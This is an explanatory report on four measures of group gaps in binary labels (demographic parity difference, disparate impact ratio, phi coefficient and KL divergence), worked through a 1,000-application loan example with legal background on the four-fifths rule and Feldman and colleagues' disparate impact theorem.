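# Four ways to measure a group gap in binary labels: demographic parity difference, disparate impact ratio, phi coefficient and KL divergence

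## Labels, groups and the two-by-two table

A bank can train a machine-learning model to screen loan applications using a file of past applications. Each row is an applicant, and one column, the label, records how the application ended. Many such files also record a trait such as sex, race or age. If the favourable label is less common in one group's rows than in another's, a model trained on the file may reproduce the gap in new decisions. Researchers in algorithmic fairness, the field that studies such gaps, have devised many statistics to describe them. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) presented an open-source toolkit from IBM whose first version included more than 71 of these statistics.

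The four measures need only the label column and the group column, provided that each takes two values. The demographic parity difference is one group's rate of favourable labels minus the other's. The disparate impact ratio is one rate divided by the other. The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, from information theory, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. When computed on recorded labels, all four are dataset metrics, which *Fair Enough*, a 2021 comparison of fairness measures, describes as "learner-independent properties of the data". Their values don't depend on which model is later trained, or on whether one is trained at all.

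### A thousand loan applications

Suppose a lender has 1,000 past applications, 600 from group a and 400 from group d. It approved 300 from group a and 120 from group d.

| | Approved (label 1) | Refused (label 0) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group a | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Group d | 120 | 280 | 400 |
| Both groups | 420 | 580 | 1,000 |

The trait that divides the rows is the sensitive attribute. Group a is the advantaged group, by convention the one expected to have the higher rate of positive labels, and group d is the disadvantaged group. The positive label is the value coded 1, here an approval. Four symbols cover the rest:

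- p_a, the label rate of group a: 300/600 = 0.50
- p_d, the label rate of group d: 120/400 = 0.30
- q, the base rate, meaning the share of all rows with a positive label: 420/1,000 = 0.42
- r, the group share, meaning group d's share of all rows: 400/1,000 = 0.40

The base rate is the average of the two label rates weighted by group size, q = (1 − r)p_a + r·p_d, so here it is 0.42 rather than the midpoint, 0.40.

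The table depends on several earlier choices, including what the label records. In the example, it records the lender's own decision. A label for repayment would give a different table, because a lender observes repayment only on loans it granted, so a repayment file from this lender would have 420 rows instead of 1,000. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) discusses this as the problem of selective labels.

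Label 1 may also stand for something other than a benefit. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan warn in *Classification*, a chapter of their fairness textbook, that people who predict loan defaults commonly code the default as the "positive" class. In *OK Aura, Be Fair With Me* (2026), a study of voice assistants, label 1 means that a recording contains the device's wake phrase, which is neither a benefit nor a harm to the speaker. The disparate impact ratio in that study describes how evenly such recordings are spread over speaker groups.

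The choice of groups matters as much. Bellamy and colleagues call a group privileged if it has historically had a systematic advantage, whereas the survey *Fairness in Machine Learning* (Caton and Haas, 2020) defines privileged groups as those more likely to be classified positively. The two definitions usually pick out the same group, but a historically disadvantaged group can have the higher rate of positive labels. Most attributes also have more than two values, so an analyst has to merge some of them to get a two-by-two table. For example, *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) sorts people in two of its datasets into "Caucasian" and "Other".

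### Three numbers fix the table

Together with the total number of rows, p_a, p_d and r determine the whole table. In the example, the share of all rows that are in group a and have a positive label is (1 − r)p_a = 0.30, and the share for group d is r·p_d = 0.12. The shares with a negative label are (1 − r)(1 − p_a) = 0.30 for group a and r(1 − p_d) = 0.28 for group d. Multiplying these shares by the 1,000 rows gives the counts.

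Ceccon and colleagues use these quantities to describe eight pairings of a dataset with a sensitive attribute. For Adult, a widely used dataset of US census records, paired with gender, they report that men make up 68% of the rows and that 31.25% of the men and 11.36% of the women earn more than $50,000. These figures imply that women earning more than $50,000 make up about 3.6% of all rows, and that the base rate is about 25%.

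A single metric has to squeeze the three numbers into one, and the formulas differ in what goes in.

| Metric | Formula | Numbers it depends on | Value at parity | Loan example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity difference | p_a − p_d | p_a, p_d | 0 | 0.20 |
| Disparate impact ratio | p_d / p_a | p_a, p_d | 1 | 0.60 |
| Phi coefficient | (p_a − p_d) × √[r(1 − r) / (q(1 − q))] | p_a, p_d, r | 0 | 0.199 |
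| KL divergence, a from d | p_a ln(p_a/p_d) + (1 − p_a) ln[(1 − p_a)/(1 − p_d)] | p_a, p_d | 0 | 0.087 |

Only phi depends on the groups' relative sizes. Suppose a second lender has the same approval rates but far fewer applicants from group d. It approves 475 of 950 applicants from group a and 15 of 50 from group d. The difference, the ratio and the KL divergence are unchanged, but phi falls from 0.199 to 0.087. Whether this sensitivity to group size is desirable depends on what one wants to measure.

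None of the four measures depends on the total number of rows. A file of 10 applicants and a file of 10 million with the same proportions get the same scores, although chance could easily produce the gap in the smaller file. The Python library themis-ml therefore returns a confidence interval along with the demographic parity difference (*Source code for themis_ml.metrics*).

### Where the four metrics agree

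Parity means equal label rates, p_a = p_d. It is the same thing as statistical independence of label and group. If the two were independent, the share of rows that are both in group a and positive would be the product of the two separate shares, (1 − r)q. The actual share exceeds that by

(1 − r)p_a − (1 − r)q = r(1 − r)(p_a − p_d),

which in the example is 0.300 − 0.252 = 0.048. As long as both groups have rows in the file, this excess is zero exactly when the rates are equal.

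If both rates lie strictly between 0 and 1, each metric reaches its parity value exactly when p_a = p_d. For the difference and the ratio, this holds because p_a − p_d = 0 and p_d/p_a = 1 are both equivalent to p_a = p_d. Phi is the difference times a positive square root, so it is zero exactly when the difference is zero.

The KL divergence takes one more step. For any positive x, ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Reversing the sign of the divergence turns its fractions upside down, and applying the inequality to both logarithms gives

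−KL = p_a ln(p_d/p_a) + (1 − p_a) ln[(1 − p_d)/(1 − p_a)] ≤ (p_d − p_a) + (p_a − p_d) = 0.

So the divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if p_d/p_a = 1.

On any given table, the four metrics therefore either all show a gap or all show none, but they can differ on how big it is and on which of two datasets has the bigger one. The difference, the ratio and phi also always identify the same group as having the higher rate of positive labels. The KL divergence has no sign, so it doesn't show which group that is.

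### The same formula on a model's predictions

The same formulas give model metrics when a trained model's predictions replace the applicants' recorded labels. The toolkit by Bellamy and colleagues has one class of functions for datasets and another for classifiers. Both include the ratio and the difference, computed on labels in the first class and on predicted labels in the second. *Data vs. Model Machine Learning Fairness Testing* (Shome, Cruz and van Deursen, 2024) gives both versions of the formulas, which differ only by the hat that marks a predicted label.

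The gap in the recorded labels can differ a good deal from the gap in a model's predictions. Google Cloud's documentation uses an invented example of 300 college applicants, 200 from California and 100 from Florida. In *Data bias metrics for Agent Platform*, 60 Californians and 20 Floridians are accepted in the recorded labels, so the difference in acceptance rates is 0.30 − 0.20 = +0.10, in California's favour. In *Model bias metrics for Agent Platform*, a model trained on these data accepts 70 Californians and 50 Floridians, so the difference is 0.35 − 0.50 = −0.15, in Florida's favour. The example is no evidence of how often real models behave like this, but it shows that a fairness figure means little unless the reader knows whether it was computed from labels or predictions.

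It also shows how comparing the two can go wrong. The AWS page *Difference in Positive Proportions in Predicted Labels (DPPL)* says that if the difference on predictions is smaller than the difference on labels, the model did not increase the bias. As signed numbers, −0.15 is smaller than +0.10, so the model passes even though the gap has grown by half and reversed direction. The themis-ml library has a function that subtracts the absolute value of the prediction gap from that of the label gap. It would return −0.05, which correctly shows that the gap widened but not that it reversed.

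People measure labels before training mainly because it only requires counting rows, doesn't depend on a particular model, and can reveal a skewed collection process before anyone spends money on a training run. Ceccon and colleagues add a legal reason, since the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible biases but doesn't specify a method. Whether a gap in the labels predicts a gap in the model has to be tested separately.

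### Names and signs

Mitchell and colleagues complained in 2018 of "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation", and two years later Caton and Haas found the names of metrics no more consistent. Even the condition p_a = p_d has several names. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, the guide to another open-source toolkit, lists independence, group fairness, statistical parity and disparate impact as other names for demographic parity. Any of these may refer to the condition or to a statistic that measures the distance from it.

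"Disparate impact" is the most confusing name, because it is also a doctrine of US discrimination law. In this report, the disparate impact ratio always means p_d/p_a. Fairlearn's developers call the corresponding function the demographic parity ratio, and say they try to keep legal terms out of their documentation. Oracle's *Fairness*, the manual for the Guardian AI package, gives "Base Rate" as another name for statistical parity. In *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025), the base rate is instead the overall proportion of positive labels, q.

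"Demographic disparity" has at least three meanings. In *Beyond Internal Data* (2025), it is the disadvantaged group's rate minus the advantaged group's. Vasquez, Domeniconi and Rangwala (2024), in *DispaRisk*, subtract in the opposite order. Amazon uses the term for a different quantity, group d's share of the refusals minus its share of the approvals. On the loan table that is 280/580 − 120/420 = 0.197, so close to the difference of 0.200 that a reader could mistake the gap for rounding error.

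The term "KL divergence" can also mislead. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) uses it to compare a dataset's mix of groups with that of a reference population, a comparison that doesn't involve the labels.

Sources differ on the sign of the gap as well as its name. AWS's *Difference in Proportions of Labels (DPL)* uses its title as the name for the difference on recorded labels and puts group a's rate first. The formulas from six sources give the following results for the 1,000 recorded loan labels.

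| Source | Order of subtraction | Difference on the loan table |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | advantaged minus disadvantaged | +0.20 |
| themis-ml | advantaged minus disadvantaged | +0.20 |
| Shome and colleagues | disadvantaged minus advantaged | −0.20 |
| Google Cloud | first slice minus second slice | +0.20 or −0.20 |
| Fairlearn | highest rate minus lowest | 0.20, never negative |
| Oracle | absolute value | 0.20, never negative |

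The disparate impact ratio also varies between implementations. Fairlearn divides the lowest rate by the highest, so its ratio cannot exceed 1. Oracle's function inverts the ratio where necessary so that it never falls below 1, which gives 1.67 instead of 0.60 for the loan example.

The coding of the group column can reverse the meaning of a result. Shome and colleagues code the advantaged group as 1, and themis-ml codes it as 0. Both formulas subtract the rate for rows coded 1 from the rate for rows coded 0, so the same column gives the same number in both, but that number means group d is behind under one convention and ahead under the other.

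## The demographic parity difference

The demographic parity difference, p_a − p_d, is 0.20 on the loan file. For every 100 applicants from each group, the lender approved 20 more from group a than from group d.

The demographic parity difference is in percentage points and is easy to misread as a relative reduction. Kamiran and Calders (2012), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, illustrate the measure with ten job applicants. Four of the five men and two of the five women succeeded, so the difference is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. They describe a woman in this dataset as "in absolute numbers, 40% less likely" to get a job, although in relative terms she is half as likely as a man.

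Calders and Verwer (2010), in *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification*, wanted to make naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats each column as separate evidence about the label, independent of a sensitive attribute. They used the demographic parity difference to measure the dependence that remained. Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2018), in *Model-based and actual independence for fairness-aware classification*, call this difference the Calders-Verwer discrimination score. An earlier paper from the same group, *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer* (Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, 2012), repeats the original example from the Adult census data. The recorded labels had a score of 0.19 between men and women. The predictions of a naive Bayes classifier trained on the data had a score of 0.34, or 0.28 when the sex column was left out.

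### The case for a difference

Kamiran and Calders start from the statistical test for whether an employer hires men at a higher rate than women. The test statistic is the difference between the two observed hiring rates divided by the standard error of that difference. An analyst can use it to judge whether chance could explain the gap, but not how severe the gap is, so Kamiran and Calders measure severity by the difference alone.

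In the loan file, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/600 + 0.3 × 0.7/400) = 0.031, so the gap of 0.20 is about 6.5 standard errors. Among the ten job applicants, the gap is twice as large, at 0.40, but its standard error is 0.28. That gap is only 1.4 standard errors and could easily be due to chance.

Kamiran and Calders say that similar arguments would support a ratio or a measure based on entropy, and that they prefer the difference partly for its "clear and intuitive meaning". The difference is easy to interpret. It always lies between −1 and 1, and it reaches either end only if every label in one group is positive and every label in the other is negative. Its sign shows which group has the higher rate of positive labels. It is defined whenever both groups have rows, whereas the disparate impact ratio also needs at least one positive label in group a.

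Swapping the two label values changes only the sign of the difference. If the lender coded refusals as 1, the rates would be 0.50 for group a and 0.70 for group d, and the difference would be −0.20. In general, (1 − p_a) − (1 − p_d) = −(p_a − p_d). The disparate impact ratio is not symmetric in this way, since it is 0.60 for approvals and 1.40 for refusals.

In *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*, Žliobaitė (2015) argues for differences over ratios, mainly because ratios are asymmetric. If the two groups in the loan file swapped approval rates, the difference would go from 0.20 to −0.20, but the ratio would go from 0.60 to 1.67, or from 0.40 below parity to 0.67 above it. Ratios also have no upper limit, and in her synthetic data they varied widely when positive labels were rare. She concludes that ratios are "much more difficult to interpret correctly" and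 advises researchers to build on differences instead.

Taking the logarithm of the ratio restores the symmetry, giving −0.51 for the original loan file and +0.51 for the reversed one. The logarithm is still sensitive to rare outcomes, though people disagree about whether that is a defect. In *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024) also choose differences over ratios, because differences have a fixed range, carry less risk of division by zero and are easier to interpret. They cite Žliobaitė for this choice, so it is not independent support.

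### The same number under other names

For binary data the difference coincides with three statistics that people use for other purposes.

One is a regression slope. Code group a as 1 and group d as 0, and fit a straight line to the labels by least squares. The slope is the covariance of label and group divided by the variance of the group column. The covariance is the excess share from the independence calculation, r(1 − r)(p_a − p_d) = 0.048, and the variance is r(1 − r) = 0.24. Dividing gives

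0.048 / 0.24 = 0.20 = p_a − p_d.

The line starts at group d's rate, 0.30, and rises to group a's rate, 0.50. Žliobaitė's survey describes a significance test based on this slope. On the loan file, the test gives 6.4 standard errors, close to the 6.5 above. Regression is useful in practice because it can include more columns. If the lender added applicants' incomes, the slope on group would estimate the gap that income doesn't account for.

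The absolute difference is also the total variation distance between the two groups' label distributions. That distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that two distributions give to each outcome. With only two outcomes, both terms are the same size:

½(|0.50 − 0.30| + |0.50 − 0.70|) = 0.20.

If a person is drawn with equal chance from either group, someone who sees only the label can best guess the group by choosing a for an approval and d for a refusal. This guess is right with probability ½(0.50 + 0.70) = 0.60, compared with 0.50 without the label. The improvement from the best guess is always half the absolute demographic parity difference.

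The third statistic is the AUC, the area under the curve that analysts use to judge how well a score separates two classes. Here it is the probability that a random member of group a has a higher label than a random member of group d, with ties counted as half. In 35% of such pairs (0.50 × 0.70) the lender approved the applicant from a and refused the one from d. In 15% (0.30 × 0.50) it did the reverse. The remaining 50% are ties, so the AUC is 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60 and 2·AUC − 1 = 0.20. (The loan file's disparate impact ratio is also 0.60, but that is a coincidence.) In general, 2·AUC − 1 is the share of pairs that favour a minus the share that favour d:

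p_a(1 − p_d) − p_d(1 − p_a) = p_a − p_d.

Žliobaitė gives the same result in the form AUC = 0.5d + 0.5, where d is the difference, and drops the AUC from her experiments on binary labels because it adds nothing. The AUC becomes useful when the label is a number. A lender that recorded the size of each loan could compute an AUC for loan size and interpret it on the same scale.

### How many labels would close the gap

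Group d has 120 approvals among 400 applicants. To match group a's rate of 0.50, it would need 200, so 80 of its 280 refusals would have to become approvals. Other ways of reaching parity require different numbers of changes.

| Change | Labels changed | Common approval rate | Total approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve more of group d | 80 | 0.50 | 500 |
| Refuse more of group a | 120 | 0.30 | 300 |
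| Both, with total approvals unchanged | 48 + 48 = 96 | 0.42 | 420 |

Kamiran and Calders prove general versions of these figures. If the number of approvals can change, the smallest share of labels that must be changed to close the gap is the smaller group's share of the rows, r, times the difference, here 0.40 × 0.20 = 8%. If total approvals must stay the same, the share is 2r(1 − r)(p_a − p_d), here 9.6%. The second case matters when a bank has limited money to lend.

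They turned the fixed-total version into a method for cleaning training data, called massaging. An algorithm first learns to score applicants by how likely they are to have a positive label. It then flips the labels of the highest-scoring refused applicants in the disadvantaged group and the same number of the lowest-scoring approved applicants in the advantaged group. For the ten job applicants, flipping one pair is enough. The pair is a woman with a score of 40%, whose label becomes positive, and a man with a score of 69%, whose label becomes negative.

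The difference alone doesn't determine these counts. The second lender, with 950 applicants from group a and 50 from group d, also has a difference of 0.20, but changing 10 labels in group d would close its gap. The number of people a gap involves is the difference multiplied by the size of the group whose labels would change.

### The largest gap a file allows

The difference can be as large as 1, but most files have totals that limit it to less. The loan file has 420 approvals and 600 applicants from group a. If the lender had given every approval to group a, p_a would be 420/600 = 0.70 and p_d would be 0, so the difference can't exceed 0.70 with these totals. Judging a difference of 0.20 against a maximum of 1 therefore understates how large it is relative to what the lender could have done.

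Žliobaitė (2015), in *On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification*, proposed a correction, the normalised difference. It divides the difference by the largest value possible at the given base rate and group share. She finds that value by imagining a queue in which every member of the advantaged group stands ahead of everyone else, and compares it to the loading of lifeboats on the Titanic with first class in front. There are two cases:

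- If approvals run out before the advantaged group does (q ≤ 1 − r), then p_a = q/(1 − r) and p_d = 0, so the maximum is q/(1 − r).
- If some approvals are left over, then p_a = 1 and p_d = (q − (1 − r))/r, so the maximum is 1 − p_d = (1 − q)/r.

The smaller of the two expressions is always the right one:

d_max = min(q/(1 − r), (1 − q)/r).

For the loan file, the largest possible difference is min(0.42/0.60, 0.58/0.40) = min(0.70, 1.45) = 0.70. The normalised difference is therefore 0.20/0.70 = 0.286, or about 29% of that maximum.

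Žliobaitė made the correction because the difference depends on how many people a classifier accepts, which makes classifiers hard to compare. A classifier that accepts nobody shows no gap, and neither does one that accepts everybody. Moving the acceptance threshold towards either extreme therefore shrinks the difference, even though the classifier ranks people as before. She trained three kinds of model on half of the Adult data, without the sex column, and measured their predictions on the other half.

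| | Share with a positive label | Difference | Normalised difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded labels | 0.247 | 0.199 | 0.544 |
| Logistic regression | 0.201 | 0.176 | 0.596 |
| Decision tree | 0.196 | 0.179 | 0.618 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.144 | 0.109 | 0.513 |

On the plain difference, all three models look fairer than the data they learned from. On the normalised difference, logistic regression and the decision tree look worse, and naive Bayes looks only slightly better. Žliobaitė concludes that the apparent improvement comes from the models making fewer positive predictions. Her table covers one experiment on one dataset, and on Adult, Calders and Verwer's naive Bayes classifier had instead raised the plain difference from 0.19 to 0.34. The arithmetic behind the warning still holds, because the largest possible difference changes with the acceptance rate.

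Her survey recommends the normalised difference for general use and accepts the plain one when both the groups and the label values are close to balanced. However, a normalised difference of 0.286 does not translate into people per hundred. The normalisation also assumes that the total number of approvals is a real constraint, which suits a university with limited places better than a lender that could approve everyone who qualifies.

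The normalised difference can also move in an unexpected direction. The second lender has q = 0.49 and r = 0.05, so its maximum possible gap is 0.49/0.95 = 0.516 and its normalised difference is 0.388, higher than the first lender's 0.286. Phi is lower for the second lender than for the first. Both statistics adjust the same gap of 0.20 for the make-up of the file, but in opposite directions.

When the disadvantaged group is ahead, the formula can produce values below −1, which Žliobaitė gives as the limit for a fully reversed gap. If the lender had approved all 400 applicants from group d and only 20 from group a, the difference would be 0.033 − 1 = −0.967, and dividing by 0.70 would give −1.38. To keep the scale between −1 and 1, an analyst has to swap the groups in the denominator whenever the difference is negative.

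### Every table of 56 people

Brzezinski and colleagues studied how fairness measures behave regardless of dataset or model. They worked with predictions, where each group has its own confusion matrix, a table that crosses actual with predicted labels. Two groups give eight counts. They generated every way of dividing 56 people among the eight cells, 553,270,671 in all, and computed six measures on each. One was statistical parity, their name for the difference in positive prediction rates between the two groups.

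The demographic parity difference, also called statistical parity, did well on most of the properties tested. Its distribution was symmetrical around zero, so it favoured neither group, and the distribution stayed the same when the majority and minority swapped places, whether among the groups or among the actual labels. However skewed the data, it kept a wide range of possible values, and the chance of getting exactly zero hardly changed. It was undefined only when one group was empty, whereas measures that compare error rates, such as the gap in true positive rates, were often undefined or had only a few possible values in skewed data. The shape of its distribution still changed with both the label proportions and the group proportions.

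These results assume that every table is equally likely, which the researchers acknowledge is a strong assumption. The results apply only partly to recorded labels. Brzezinski and colleagues made *actual* positives scarce, but the predictions could still vary freely. In a dataset metric, the base rate is the rate of the labels being compared, so scarce positives limit the values the difference can take. If only 2 of 56 people have a positive label and each group has 28 members, the difference can only be 0.071, 0 or −0.071, whereas the study found a wide range for predictions.

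### The 0.1 cut-off

Many researchers treat a difference below 0.1 as acceptable. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, uses this threshold across eight evaluations, from criminal justice to education, and calls it "a research convention rather than a binding legal standard". Narla still builds the threshold into a monitoring method, which adds up any excess of a model's difference over 0.1, after an allowance of 0.01, and raises an alert when the total passes a set limit. AWS gives no threshold for its version of the metric. Its documentation says that the difference should be "close enough to 0" and that whether a large value is a problem depends on the situation.

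The loan file's difference of 0.20 is twice the conventional limit of 0.1. The lender would have needed 41 more approvals in group d to get below the limit. In very small files, the limit cannot separate small gaps from large ones. With Kamiran and Calders's five men and five women, changing one label moves the difference by 0.2, so any gap exceeds 0.1.

A low approval rate causes the opposite problem. If the first lender had approved only 50 people, all of them from group a, its difference would be 50/600 = 0.083. The lender would meet the convention even though it refused every applicant from group d, and its normalised difference would be 1.

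The 0.1 threshold matches the better-known US guideline of a ratio of at least 0.8 only when group a's rate is 0.50. Group a has that rate in the loan file, so both thresholds fall at an approval rate of 0.40 for group d. A difference of 0.1 would mean a ratio of 0.89 if group a's rate were 0.90, and a ratio of 0.50 if group a's rate were 0.20.

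## The disparate impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The disparate impact ratio, p_d/p_a, is 0.60 on the loan file, so an applicant from group d was 60% as likely to get a loan as an applicant from group a. The ratio is the demographic parity difference in another form:

p_d/p_a = 1 − (p_a − p_d)/p_a.

The disparate impact ratio measures the gap relative to group a's rate. In the loan file, the gap of 0.20 is 40% of group a's rate of 0.50, so the ratio is 1 − 0.40 = 0.60.

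The ratio is popular because a value below 0.8 is a warning sign under US employment regulation. The lender would have had to approve 160 applicants from group d instead of 120 to reach 0.8.

### From Griggs to the four-fifths rule

In the 1960s, Duke Power, a North Carolina utility, required a high school diploma and passing scores on intelligence tests for its better jobs. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court held that such requirements could break employment discrimination law even if the employer did not intend to discriminate, unless they were related to job performance. The Court cited 1960 census figures showing that 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men, so the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate was 0.35. The decision founded the doctrine of disparate impact, which covers neutral-looking practices with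 unequal results, as distinct from disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination.

The Court did not say how unequal the results had to be. Enforcement agencies wanted a figure they could use, and in 1978 four of them adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. One was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law and describes the Guidelines as principles to help employers comply with it.

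The four-fifths rule is in paragraph 4(D), at 29 CFR 1607.4(D) in the federal code. It concerns the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants whom the employer selects. The agencies will generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, and will generally not regard a higher rate as such evidence. The paragraph then qualifies both halves of the rule:

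- A smaller gap may still count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer's actions discouraged members of one group from applying.
- A larger gap may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting made the pool of applicants unusual.
- When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may look at a longer period, or at results from the same procedure elsewhere.

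These provisos can change the conclusion drawn from the ratio. If a large employer hires 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,800 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.96, but the gap is 2.8 standard errors, so it could still count as adverse impact if it mattered in practice. An employer that hires 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women has the same ratio as the lender, 0.60, but its gap is only 0.9 standard errors and could easily be chance.

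### From a hiring rule to a dataset metric

*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) restates the rule as a property of a dataset. The dataset has a group column, a column of yes-or-no outcomes and any number of other columns. It has disparate impact if the rate of favourable outcomes in the minority group is at most 0.8 times the majority group's rate.

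The definition applies to any such file, whether it records hiring, lending or something else, and it leaves out the provisos. Feldman and colleagues note in a footnote that it ignores statistical significance and the population beyond the file, although some legal scholars have argued for considering both. They add that disparate impact is not illegal in itself, because an employer can defend a practice as a business necessity, and that the Supreme Court has resisted a "rigid mathematical formula" for it. For attributes with more than two values, they compare each group separately with a default group.

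They wanted to certify that no classifier trained on a file's other columns could have disparate impact, and to repair a file that fails this test. Their repair changes the other columns so that they no longer predict a person's group, but it leaves the recorded outcomes alone. A repaired loan file would therefore still have a disparate impact ratio of 0.60 in its labels. Kamiran and Calders's massaging instead changes labels and keeps the other columns.

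### Reasons to divide

*No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of fair learning, gives the most detailed recent defence of ratios. It compares groups by the average cost that a decision rule imposes on them, such as their error rates. Demographic parity is the special case in which a positive prediction counts as the cost, and the arithmetic is the same for recorded labels.

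Than's main argument concerns rare outcomes. A limit on the difference treats rates of 0.51 and 0.50 the same as rates of 0.02 and 0.01, because both pairs differ by 0.01. But the higher rate is only 1.02 times the lower in the first pair and twice the lower in the second.

For the same reason, a limit on the difference does not usefully limit the ratio unless the analyst also knows the rates. For example, a lender that approves few people can meet the 0.1 convention while refusing everyone in group d.

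Than also points out that a difference can shrink while the relative gap widens. Suppose a model wrongly rejects 20% of one group and 10% of another, and an update cuts these rates to 12% and 4%. Both groups are better off, and the difference falls from 0.10 to 0.08. But the ratio of the first group's rate to the second's rises from 2 to 3.

Practice outside machine learning also supports using the ratio. Epidemiologists call the same calculation relative risk, the rate of a disease among exposed people divided by the rate among everyone else. A relative risk of 1.5 means the disease is 50% more common among exposed people, whether the baseline rate is one in a thousand or three in ten. Regulators have written standards such as the four-fifths rule as ratios, so a developer who controls the ratio can meet them directly.

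The disparate impact ratio is only partly comparable to relative risk in epidemiology. Relative risk usually compares rates of a harm, while the disparate impact ratio compares rates of a benefit, and the ratio of approval rates does not determine the ratio of refusal rates. Epidemiologists also report risk differences to show how many extra people fall ill. Regulation is a reason to use the ratio only where a regulator uses one, and only to the extent that the regulation is sound.

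Than concedes that a ratio can mislead when both rates are tiny. If error rates in two groups are 0.0003 and 0.0001, one is three times the other, but a few cases could produce or erase the gap. Than's remedy is a floor, written c, on the denominator:

ratio = (rate of one group) / max(rate of the other group, c).

With c = 0.01, the ratio in this example falls from 3 to 0.03. The formula gives the ordinary ratio when the rate in the denominator is above the floor. Below the floor, it divides by a constant, so the result is proportional to the other group's rate. Žliobaitė had rejected ratios partly because they swing widely when positive labels are rare. Than values the same sensitivity but has to remove it below a rate that the analyst must choose.

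### Guessing the group from the decision

Feldman and colleagues also proved a theorem that connects the disparate impact ratio to a prediction problem. In their setting, Alice runs an algorithm that makes decisions, and Bob has to check it for disparate impact without seeing how it works. Alice may not use the group column, and Bob has all the other columns. Some of these may be proxy features, columns that carry information about group membership, as the diploma did in *Griggs*.

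Bob tries to predict each person's group from the other columns. If he can't, Alice's decisions can't separate the groups much either, because he could otherwise use her decision rule to guess the group. The theorem makes this precise in four steps, which the loan file can illustrate.

**The ratio as a test result.** Treat an approval as a test for belonging to group a, in the way a doctor treats a blood test for a disease. The test's sensitivity is the share of group a that it correctly flags, p_a = 0.50. Its specificity is the share of group d that it correctly leaves unflagged, 1 − p_d = 0.70. Doctors combine these in the positive likelihood ratio:

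sensitivity / (1 − specificity) = p_a/p_d = 0.50/0.30 = 1.67.

The likelihood ratio measures how much an approval changes the odds that an applicant belongs to group a. Among all applicants, those odds are 600 to 400, or 1.5 to 1. Among approved applicants, they are 300 to 120, or 2.5 to 1, which is about 1.67 times as high. The disparate impact ratio is the reciprocal of this likelihood ratio, 0.60.

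**The balanced error rate.** As before, the best guess from the decision alone is group a for an approval and group d for a refusal. Its balanced error rate (BER) is the plain average of the two groups' error rates, whatever their sizes:

BER = [(1 − p_a) + p_d]/2 = (0.50 + 0.30)/2 = 0.40.

Random guessing has a BER of 0.5. A classifier with a BER above 0.5 becomes better than random if Bob reverses its guesses, so 0.5 is effectively the worst BER.

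**From disparate impact to predictability.** Write β for the share of group d that the decision rule selects. If the rule has a ratio of 0.8 or less, group a's rate must be at least β/0.8 = 1.25β. Putting these rates into the formula gives

BER ≤ (1 + β − 1.25β)/2 = 1/2 − β/8.

So Bob can use any decision rule with disparate impact to predict the group with a BER of at most 1/2 − β/8. For the loan file, β = 0.30, so the threshold is 0.4625. The actual BER is 0.40, which is below the threshold, as it must be for a file with a ratio of 0.60.

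**From predictability to disparate impact.** The argument also works in reverse. Suppose Bob uses postcodes and job titles to identify 70% of group a and 60% of group d correctly, so his BER is (0.30 + 0.40)/2 = 0.35. A decision rule that selects everyone his predictor places in group a would select 70% of group a and 40% of group d, a ratio of 0.57, without using the group column. In general, a predictor with a BER at or below 1/2 − β/8 gives a decision rule with a ratio of 0.8 or less, where β is now the share of group d that the rule selects.

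The theorem therefore concerns what some decision rule could do with the columns, and the rule in the last step deliberately sorts people by group. An ordinary model trained to predict repayment might never do that. The certificate also depends on how well Bob can predict the group. If he fails, the columns may carry no information about the group, or his method may have been too weak to find it. Feldman and colleagues note that a better classifier makes a more sensitive detector. In their experiments, three classifiers trained on certified files showed no disparate impact.

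Proxies are hard to remove. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, corrected a scoring system's decisions wherever sensitive attributes and their known proxies had changed them. The disparate impact ratio rose substantially but stayed below the legal threshold, because columns that Barach had counted as merit, such as education, also carried information about the group.

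### Why the bound empties

The threshold 1/2 − β/8 moves towards 1/2 as β shrinks, which makes the theorem weak for rare selections.

| Group d's selection rate (β) | Group a's rate at a ratio of 0.8 | BER threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.30 | 0.375 | 0.4625 |
| 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| 0.008 | 0.01 | 0.499 |

In the last row, Bob has to distinguish a BER of 0.499 from the 0.5 of a coin toss. The ratio is the same as in the first row, but the decision is now almost no help in predicting a person's group, because the decision maker refuses nearly everyone. If β is uncertain, Feldman and colleagues advise using the lowest plausible value. For a β between 0.20 and 0.40, the threshold would be between 0.475 and 0.45, and the cautious choice is 0.475 because it flags more files.

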